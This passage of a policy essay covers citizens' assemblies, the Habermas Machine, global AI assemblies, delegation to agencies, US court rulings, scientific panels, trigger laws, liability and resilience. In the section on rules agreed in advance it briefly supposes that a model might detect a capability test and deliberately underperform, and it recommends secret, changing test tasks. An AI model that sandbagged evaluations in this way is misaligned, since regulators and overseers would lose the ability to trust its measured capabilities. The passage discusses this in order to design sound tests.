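An assembly can therefore affect a whole society mainly through the decisions that follow it. Ireland has the best-known record. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 percent of voters approved it two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, then spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 64 percent of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018, with 66 percent in favor.

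Irish assemblies had unusual advantages. The constitution can be changed only by referendum, politicians welcomed help with a subject they had avoided for decades, and public opinion had been moving in the same direction for years. Even in Ireland, assemblies do not guarantee success. In March 2024, 68 percent of voters rejected an amendment on families and 74 percent rejected one on carers. Both amendments had grown out of a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

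France's convention on climate change had a much harder task. President Macron set it up after the Yellow Vests defeated his diesel tax, and asked 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. After nine months they made 149 proposals. Macron had promised that, "without filter", he would put the proposals to parliament or to voters, or enact them directly as regulations, but he immediately rejected three.

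In spring 2021, as the main climate bill was going through parliament, the French environmental news site Reporterre compared the assembly's proposals with what the government had done. It counted about 15 proposals (10 percent) as adopted in full, 55 (37 percent) as weakened and 79 (53 percent) as rejected. The government's own count was far more favourable because it included measures it had partly carried out or only begun. For example, the assembly's members had wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only three routes.

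Taiwan has used a cheaper method that is open to volunteers. On Polis, a free online tool, people write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, so they gain little by insulting anyone. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports, much as bridging-based ranking does.

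In 2015 the Taiwanese government used Polis to discuss Uber, the ride-hailing company. Participants split into a pro-Uber camp and a pro-taxi camp, but most people in both wanted drivers to be properly insured and licensed. The government wrote these requirements into new rules the following year, though its disputes with Uber continued.

Taiwan added a lottery when it consulted the public on a problem closer to AI: fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted about 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for views on the advertisements. It then chose about 450 of the people who volunteered and had them talk online in groups of about ten. They supported making platforms check advertisers' identities and share responsibility for victims' losses. In July parliament passed a law imposing similar duties. Audrey Tang,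 who was digital minister during the assembly, has said such advertisements later fell by more than 90 percent.

| Case | Participants | Who set the question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion (2016–17) | 99 citizens and a judge | Parliament | 66 percent approved repeal in a referendum |
| France, climate (2019–20) | 150 citizens | The government | About 10 percent of proposals adopted in full by spring 2021 |
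| Taiwan, Uber (2015) | Online volunteers | Officials and civic volunteers | Shared demands entered the new rules |
| Taiwan, fraudulent advertisements (2024) | About 450 citizens | The digital ministry | A law within four months |

The French proposals threatened several large industries at once, while few people openly defended fraudulent advertisements. Taiwan's ministry also wanted to act already. The assembly probably showed legislators that strict rules would be popular, but the fall in advertisements, if Tang's figure is right, is better evidence that the law worked than that the assembly did. Assemblies seem to help most when a government is willing to act but afraid of the public's reaction. They have a much poorer record of overcoming organised opposition.

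### The Habermas Machine

AI might make deliberation easier to run, so that far more people could take part. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimacy rests on reasoned public debate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in a 2024 *Science* paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

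Each member of a small group writes their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings by comparing the drafts two at a time.

Suppose five people are discussing gene-edited food. Draft A would require labels on all of it, draft B only on food with altered nutrients or allergens, and draft C on none. The model predicts that two people would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Draft B beats A by three to two and C by three to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. The five people then criticise the winning draft, and the system writes new versions in response and ranks those. Finally, the people judge the result themselves.

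More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided issue. The successful statements reflected dissenters' views as well as the majority's. The researchers found similar results with a demographically representative group of 200.

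The human mediators were other recruits, not professionals, and a 56 percent preference is modest. Participants did not exchange messages, so they could not have the kind of conversation that seemed to matter in deliberative polls. The machine also did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief would get a clear statement of that belief.

Since then, public bodies have mostly used AI for the simpler job of summarising what people write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the examples of Engaged California, which collected views on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, which analysed more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Bakker has suggested a much larger project, in which models would draft a worldwide constitution for AI from the public's answers.

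Weinberg thinks governments are not ready to supervise AI tools for deliberation. An AI summary of 10,000 comments on a transport plan might drop 200 about one immigrant neighbourhood, or file them under a vague heading such as "community impact", and nobody would notice. Public bodies have few staff who could check. They issue loose specifications that contractors interpret freely, and they often give up their right to audit the software or make poor use of it. These tools also have no established standard, unlike election equipment, which has international monitoring norms.

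Weinberg wants independent tests that compare AI summaries with human ones, and a ban on public use of any tool that omits more dissenting views than human summarizers do. Governments could also show participants how the software classified their comments and let them object. These measures need staff more than new technology. They would also give officials a record they could defend if the losing side claimed the software was rigged.

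The Habermas Machine already predicts how members would rank a draft, so an official in a hurry might use those predictions instead of asking anyone. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes criticism of such simulations from two contributors. Even if simulated citizens gave plausible answers, real citizens would have no reason to feel that they had taken part.

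### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed using deliberation between countries to solve the assurance problem between the United States and China. They had already argued for such deliberation with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires both verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Independent evaluators could supply the verification, and an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity would be the witness.

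The proposal is narrower than a demand to stop AI. Tang told a Japanese television programme that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems beyond human understanding should go instead to areas known to be safe (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) uses the Montreal Protocol as a model of shared rules that work where voluntary pledges fail. But DuPont had a replacement for CFCs to sell, and it is less clear what a company would sell in place of a more powerful AI model.

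An in-person global assembly would take years to organise, so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models turn the answers into a draft within months.
- People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
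- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the draft.

Some evidence suggests that the early stages are feasible. In 2022, Meta held small-group online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 Claude users in a single week. Neither exercise was meant to reassure a rival government.

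Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. She also accepts the finding of an investigation by The Economist that AI models can have more extreme values than any society. She recommends reporting results by region so that real disagreements remain visible.

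These answers do not show that the proposal would work between the United States and China, where it is needed most. The three chatbots that Landemore names as having the necessary reach (ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI) are not officially available in mainland China, so the first stage would miss most of China's population unless Chinese companies joined in. At the final stage, an assembly of 100 drawn in proportion to population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. American senators might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and the Chinese government might doubt the independence of a process that American companies had started.

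The assembly could still help by questioning the evaluators in public, which would make it harder for either government to dismiss their findings. It could also show each side that people in the other country accept the drawbacks of slowing down. But a government deciding whether to trust its rival mainly wants to know what that rival's leaders will do, and ordinary citizens can't promise that. The assembly also can't vouch for what happens in places its evaluators haven't entered.

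Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though doing so damages their reputation. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. This threat would work against most countries, but the United States designs the leading chips and would itself decide whether to withhold them.

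### Why should anyone outside the room accept the result?

The most basic objection to giving assemblies power is that everyone else would have to "blindly defer" to people they did not choose and can't remove, as the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members start out resembling the public, but the process is meant to change their minds. By the end they may hold opinions that most citizens reject, and those citizens have not heard the arguments that persuaded the members. This gap can be large. Republicans who stayed at home would have had little reason to accept a 40-point shift among the Republicans who went to Dallas for America in One Room.

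Defenders reply, correctly, that people already defer to legislators and judges. But voters can remove legislators, and judges must give reasons based on existing law. A better response is to let the assembly advise and the public decide, as in Ireland. Lafont herself supports assemblies that inform public debate or challenge a government's decisions.

Oregon has tested this use. A panel of about two dozen voters studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' pamphlet. In a survey experiment during the 2010 election, people who read one panel's critical statement on a measure about mandatory prison sentences were much less likely to support the measure than people who had not. The measure still passed with 57 percent of the vote. The statement gave readers reasons they could judge for themselves, but many voters never saw it.

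Whoever sets the question and picks the experts can also steer an assembly. If a government asked how to build data centres quickly, the members might never discuss whether to build them. America in One Room used an advisory committee with opposing views to check the briefing papers, and many assemblies let members call their own witnesses. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further safeguard. It ranks arrangements by how much power the authority gives up, from hearing advice, to having to adopt it unless a set procedure allows a veto, to being bound by it. At a higher level, the authority commits in advance to hold an assembly whenever a certain event occurs, such as the planned release of a new model, so it can no longer avoid awkward subjects by never asking about them.

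More power also makes mistakes more harmful. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a process with uninformed or unrepresentative members could bind an institution to a bad decision. AI companies have stayed near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model. It trained a research model on the results, but used only one of the clauses to train a model it released. According to Landemore, the company relied on a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts when it wrote a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

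Global assemblies have had trouble finding anyone to listen. In early 2024 Landemore described plans to launch a permanent one at a United Nations summit that September. Six months after the summit, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were still setting it up, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still recommending ways to give citizens a place in the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

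Governments may also already know much of what an assembly would tell them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. An assembly could add detail that polls lack, such as how much economic growth people would give up, or which risks would justify letting China catch up. That detail would help a government that wanted to act, but it would give an unwilling one little reason to change its mind.

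Speed is another difficulty, since France's convention took nine months, whereas the American government restricted Anthropic's models within weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes that an assembly meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do. It could meet again afterwards to judge whether they had acted legitimately. The June restrictions would have been easier to defend if citizens had already agreed on what justifies withdrawing a model.

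Outside publicity can undo the work of even a well-run assembly. In 2004, an assembly of about 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. It won 58 percent of the vote in a referendum the next year, just short of the required 60. When Ontario's assembly proposed a different system in 2007, most of the press was hostile and 63 percent of voters chose to keep the old one. AI companies with tens of millions of dollars for campaigning could mount a stronger attack on an assembly that threatened their business, and covert operators could invent citizens who claim to have been silenced.

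Organisers can reduce this danger by broadcasting the hearings, publishing the minority's arguments and holding any referendum soon after the report. Members can also argue publicly for their conclusions. A nurse or bus driver who changed her mind may convince people who distrust both experts and politicians, although she still has to reach them through the same newspapers, feeds and chatbots as everyone else.

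## Can institutions act well without an informed public?

Some institutional designs assume that public debate will stay poor. They give decisions to specialists, settle them in advance, or leave them to courts, so that a government can still act sensibly when most voters are misinformed or distracted. A legislature or court still has to set up these arrangements, and the public can later turn against them.

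### Independent agencies

Delegation means handing decisions, within set limits, to an agency, court or expert body that voters control only indirectly. Central banks are the best-studied case. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why elected governments struggle to keep promises about inflation. Once firms and unions have set prices and wages expecting low inflation, a government can cut interest rates to create a short boom. People learn to expect this, so prices rise faster without the boom. Officials who don't face elections have less reason to break the promise.

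Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew about as fast as the others. Adam Posen replied that independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because countries with powerful financial industries wanted both low inflation and a central bank that would deliver it.

Even if independence works for central banks, that is weak evidence that it would work for AI regulators. Inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every month, and a bank can reverse a bad decision at its next meeting. AI safety has no such number, so an AI agency could relax its tests for years before anyone noticed the harm.

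Drug regulation is a closer comparison, because companies must satisfy the regulator before they sell a drug. In 1960 a firm applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety despite the firm's repeated complaints. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only a handful in America. The public knew nothing of the dispute until a *Washington Post* article in July 1962, so Kelsey's decision did not depend on an informed public. But Congress had been stuck on a bill to strengthen drug regulation, and passed it only after the public learned of the dispute, within three months of the article.

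Agencies can also come to serve the interests of the industries they supervise, which political scientists call capture. Drug companies' fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on new medicines. In 2021 the agency approved an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, although none of its eleven outside advisers had accepted the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three of them resigned, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. An AI regulator would be more exposed to capture, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them or could earn far more by joining them.

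### The limits American courts have set

American agencies have recently lost some of the freedom that made delegation attractive. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still consult the agency, and if the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, they must respect it.

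Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted how agencies fared in 91 cases over the first 14 months.

| How the court settled the meaning of the law | Cases | Agency wins | Agency wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had already settled it | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| The law was clear | 19 | 4 | 21 |
| The law gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89 |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous law | 49 | 27 | 55 |
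| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57 |

Earlier studies had put agencies' success rate under Chevron above 70 percent. Goodwin and Holm work for a group that favours regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts that the rate has fallen but welcomes this as a sign that courts are correcting agencies that exceeded their powers. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* thought success rates had stayed fairly steady. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 appeal decisions, warns that such rates are hard to interpret, partly because people choose which rules to challenge and may bring weaker or stronger cases after the law changes.

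Based on these figures, an AI law that tells an agency to set whatever thresholds "in its judgment" protect public safety is still likelier to survive in court than one that forbids "dangerous" models and leaves judges to decide what that means. But a divided Congress often passes vague laws because it can't agree on precise ones, and the judges who interpret those laws are divided too. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) found that the federal labour board won 70 percent of its cases before panels with a majority of Republican appointees and 81 percent before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees.

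A second ruling removed much of the agencies' protection from the president. A 1935 precedent had allowed Congress to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In June 2026 the court overruled it by six votes to three and upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the dissenting justices counted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among these bodies. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the court ruled by five votes to four that one of its governors could stay in office for now.

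The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) appealed to democratic accountability, reasoning that voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. The official summary of the decision denies that independence leads to "a promised land of technocratic governance". In practice, though, voters judge a president on everything at once, so they can rarely punish one bad decision about AI. Formal independence is also not always necessary. Presidents have always been able to fire the head of the EPA, and the agency still removed lead from petrol.

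Congress could respond by requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority that includes the minority party, before it acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could also stop the agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would let some members block action, as happens in Congress, even though the agency was supposed to avoid that problem.

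### Scientific panels

A scientific panel tries to settle the facts for governments and leaves the decision to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the model people most often propose for AI. Two efforts already do similar work. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, after hosting a summit in 2023. The United Nations General Assembly created its own AI panel in August 2025.

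| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Panel leaders, from nominations by governments and others | The chair, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries | The General Assembly appoints 40 |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the main summary line by line | They comment, but the writers decide | None line by line |
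| Usual interval between main reports | Five to eight years | One year, with shorter updates | One year |
| Recommends policies | No | No | No |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This makes the IPCC slow and its summaries cautious, but a government that has approved every sentence can't easily disown the findings later. The AI panels gave up that advantage to publish faster. They had little choice, since a report that took seven years would describe models that were obsolete by the time it appeared. The drawback showed in early 2026, when the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's membership, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

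Panels are most useful for noticing problems, but the IPCC's record suggests they do little to make governments act on them. Emissions kept rising through six rounds of its reports. Panels may also have less evidence on AI than on climate. Thousands of independent scientists measure the atmosphere, while AI companies hold much of the data on their most capable models. A panel that depends on those companies for data would be in much the same position as the officials who relied on the lead industry's research.

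The Montreal Protocol made expert assessment part of its decision-making. Its members must review their controls at least every four years, based on new scientific assessments. They can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without another round of ratification. In 1990 and 1992 they used this power to turn a promise to halve CFC use into a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries.

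### Rules agreed in advance

Legislators can make a similar bargain at home by writing a trigger into a law, so that new duties begin when a measurement passes a set threshold. They can agree on such a rule more easily before anyone knows which company it will hurt. Choosing what to measure is harder. California's law on frontier models uses computing power, which is easy to count but becomes a poor guide to danger as methods improve. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and the law would no longer cover it.

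Suppose a law instead bases its requirements on what models can do. Developers must test each new model on 100 simulated break-ins to company networks. If the model succeeds in 30 or more, three requirements apply without a new vote: the developer must protect the model against theft, let outside examiners test it, and wait 60 days before general release while hospitals and power companies repair the weaknesses it found.

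A test of this size would sometimes give the wrong result. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent would reach 30 successes by luck about 15 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 35 percent would fall short about 12 percent of the time. With 400 simulations and a threshold of 120 successes, both error rates would fall below 2 percent. More simulations would not help if a company trained its model to do badly on the test, or if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The examiners would therefore need to keep some tasks secret and change them often.

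A trigger helps mainly by changing what happens in a deadlock. In the earlier model of a polarized legislature, pivotal legislators at 25 and 75 could not agree to repair rules that had weakened from 50 to 30. A trigger can restore the rules to 50 without a new agreement, and the same deadlock then prevents legislators from reversing the change.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can help or harm depending on what replaces the law. If the rules on AI fell to 0 on expiry, the legislator at 25 would accept a new law as strict as 50 but could hold out for 25. If expiry brought a complete ban, the legislator at 75 would accept rules as loose as 50 but could hold out for 75. In practice, expiry usually restores the rules that applied before the law, as it did when Congress let the federal assault weapons ban lapse in 2004. Sunset clauses also don't guarantee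 a serious review. Congress made permanent fourteen of the sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire after four years.

Compulsory review is milder. An agency must report by a set date on whether the threshold still makes sense, and the law stays in force in the meantime. This suits laws that would be dangerous to let lapse, but legislators can ignore the report.

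Those who set a rule in advance can change it when its limits start to take effect, as the EU did with its AI Act. Companies can withdraw their promises even more easily. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to *Time*.

### Liability

Liability lets courts act without any prior agreement on policy. Someone harmed by a technology sues the company responsible for it, and a judge or jury decides whether the company should have prevented the harm. The case needs one injured person and a lawyer, and the court can order the company to hand over documents that reporters and regulators never saw.

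A lawsuit over chatbots shows how this can work. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. That autumn the company announced it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. The lawsuit was one of several pressures on the company, and a settlement leaves no ruling for other developers to follow. Still, the change came faster than most legislation does.

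Courts often judge carelessness by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If spending $15 million lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so a careful company would spend it. But a company worth only $500 million can't lose more than that. The precaution saves its owners an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs, so they have a financial reason to skip it. Compulsory insurance reduces this problem, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters feared from AI.

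Plaintiffs also have to trace their harm to a defendant. A child with lead in her blood could not have shown which refinery it came from. Legislators can also block lawsuits by whole classes of victims, as Congress did when it shielded websites from most suits over what their users post.

### Resilience

Every design so far tries to control the technology or its makers. Resilience instead limits the damage when control fails. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it the central one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that it will be enough to make models behave well or keep them from people who would misuse them.

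Kapoor and colleagues also think the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in the models, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Institutions can therefore give people stability during the change, provided they reform. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could test drugs faster without lowering their standards, perhaps with more computer simulation, whereas enthusiasts tend to overlook the delay and sceptics treat it as decisive. Public pressure alone won't correct excessive delay, because a regulator gets the blame for approving a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it existed.

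Resilience depends less on good public debate than control does. In the terms of Seger's threshold argument, it lowers the threshold that debate has to meet. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from an AI-assisted attack, a software fault or a flood, and nobody has to agree on which is most likely.

Resilience is also slow and expensive to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, are more pessimistic, arguing that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones and that society has lost its ability to absorb the resulting shocks. Their first claim is plausible for cyberattacks, because a defender must find every weakness and an attacker needs only one.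 Their second is hard to reconcile with the ozone layer's recovery or the speed of COVID-19 vaccines. But no reform can make a society resilient to a disaster that destroys its ability to recover.

### Do people accept decisions made for them?

Low trust in politicians does not make people hostile to expert rule in general. Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella (2017) found in European surveys that people who trusted political institutions less were more likely to want experts to make decisions. This matches the American poll in which independent experts were the most popular choice to regulate AI. Trust in scientists has also held up better than trust in politicians. It is lower among Republicans, 66 percent of whom had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in a late 2024 Pew survey, compared with 88 percent of Democrats.

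People who approve of experts in the abstract may still reject a decision they dislike. In a series of experiments, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether they liked the result than on how officials had reached it. Delegation may therefore meet little opposition while it produces results people want, then lose support when it imposes visible burdens.

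In November 2011, during a debt crisis in Italy, the economist Mario Monti formed a government of unelected specialists. It was popular at first. After fifteen months of tax rises and pension cuts, Monti's alliance won about 10 percent of the vote, while the anti-establishment Five Star Movement won a quarter. A recession would have hurt any government, but voters who wanted to reject Monti's policies had few established parties to turn to, because the main ones had supported him in parliament.

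Delegation is safest where it doesn't depend on mass cooperation. Vaccination did depend on it, but a central bank can set interest rates without the public's cooperation, and an AI regulator would deal with a handful of large developers.

Officials who answer to voters only indirectly also risk losing touch with them. The second working group at the Columbia meeting took the information environment as given and looked for ways around it. As Haines reports, Kris Rose presented a "Signal Forum", in which an AI tool would sort residents' concerns, and libraries, chambers of commerce and similar bodies would answer them through channels people already trust. John Gastil proposed a public platform where citizens could tell officials about problems between elections, and officials would have to report how they used the information. Jennifer Forestal wanted places for ordinary discussion tied to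 real local decisions, because people reason differently depending on the groups they belong to.

These ideas would give an agency better warning of trouble than opinion polls do. But a political faction could capture the platforms, or appear to, so Haines suggests monitoring whether the users represent the community. Another proposal, written by Anthropic's model Claude, aims to change politicians' incentives. In most American districts, fewer than 15 percent of registered voters effectively choose a party's candidate, which rewards inflammatory messages to a committed minority. The proposal would take that choice away from primary voters, but both parties would have to agree.

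### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan takes the distrust of voters much further. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that people have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. An ignorant majority violates that right by imposing its choices on everyone else. He therefore suggests experimenting with epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more political knowledge.

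In one version, everyone still votes, but they also answer a short quiz on basic political facts and record details such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the whole population would have voted if everyone had passed the quiz. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a limit on AI. Of the 200 who pass, 70 percent support it, and of the 800 who fail, 40 percent do. The limit would lose an ordinary count with 46 percent. If those who passed are otherwise similar to everyone else, the estimated support is 70 percent, and the limit becomes law.

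Adjusting for income and race partly answers the worry that a quiz would favour the privileged, but the result still depends on assuming that knowledge alone explains the remaining difference. Whoever writes the questions could also decide close votes. American history gives little reason to trust them, since officials in southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Knowing more facts doesn't reliably make people less partisan, either. Landemore objects that a selected group may share the same blind spots. David Estlund, another philosopher, objects that being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others, and a majority that cast 54 percent of the votes against a law and still lost would probably agree.

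Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been harmless or had mixed effects, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make at home. If one adult in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be thousands of potential attackers, and deterring nearly all of them would not be enough.

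Bostrom concludes that a world facing such a technology could protect itself only with extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them. He argues that survival might require this under certain conditions, but he does not recommend building it now.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the politics this would create. A threat is usually direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers against risks could spread to almost anything and never end. They also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear it would be "a global security elite" acting within existing hierarchies and passing off its own interests as everyone's.

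Bostrom's defenders can reply that these dangers are better than extinction, and they are right if somebody draws a black ball. But the authorities would have to identify it correctly, often before anyone had used it, and the same powers would let them silence people who thought they were wrong. A single world authority would also lose the chance to learn by comparing countries with different policies. Falling lead levels in American children's blood gave other countries evidence that a ban worked. If one government had decided for the whole world in 1926, on the advice of that year's expert committee, every country would have kept leaded petrol and none could have shown the others the benefits of a ban.
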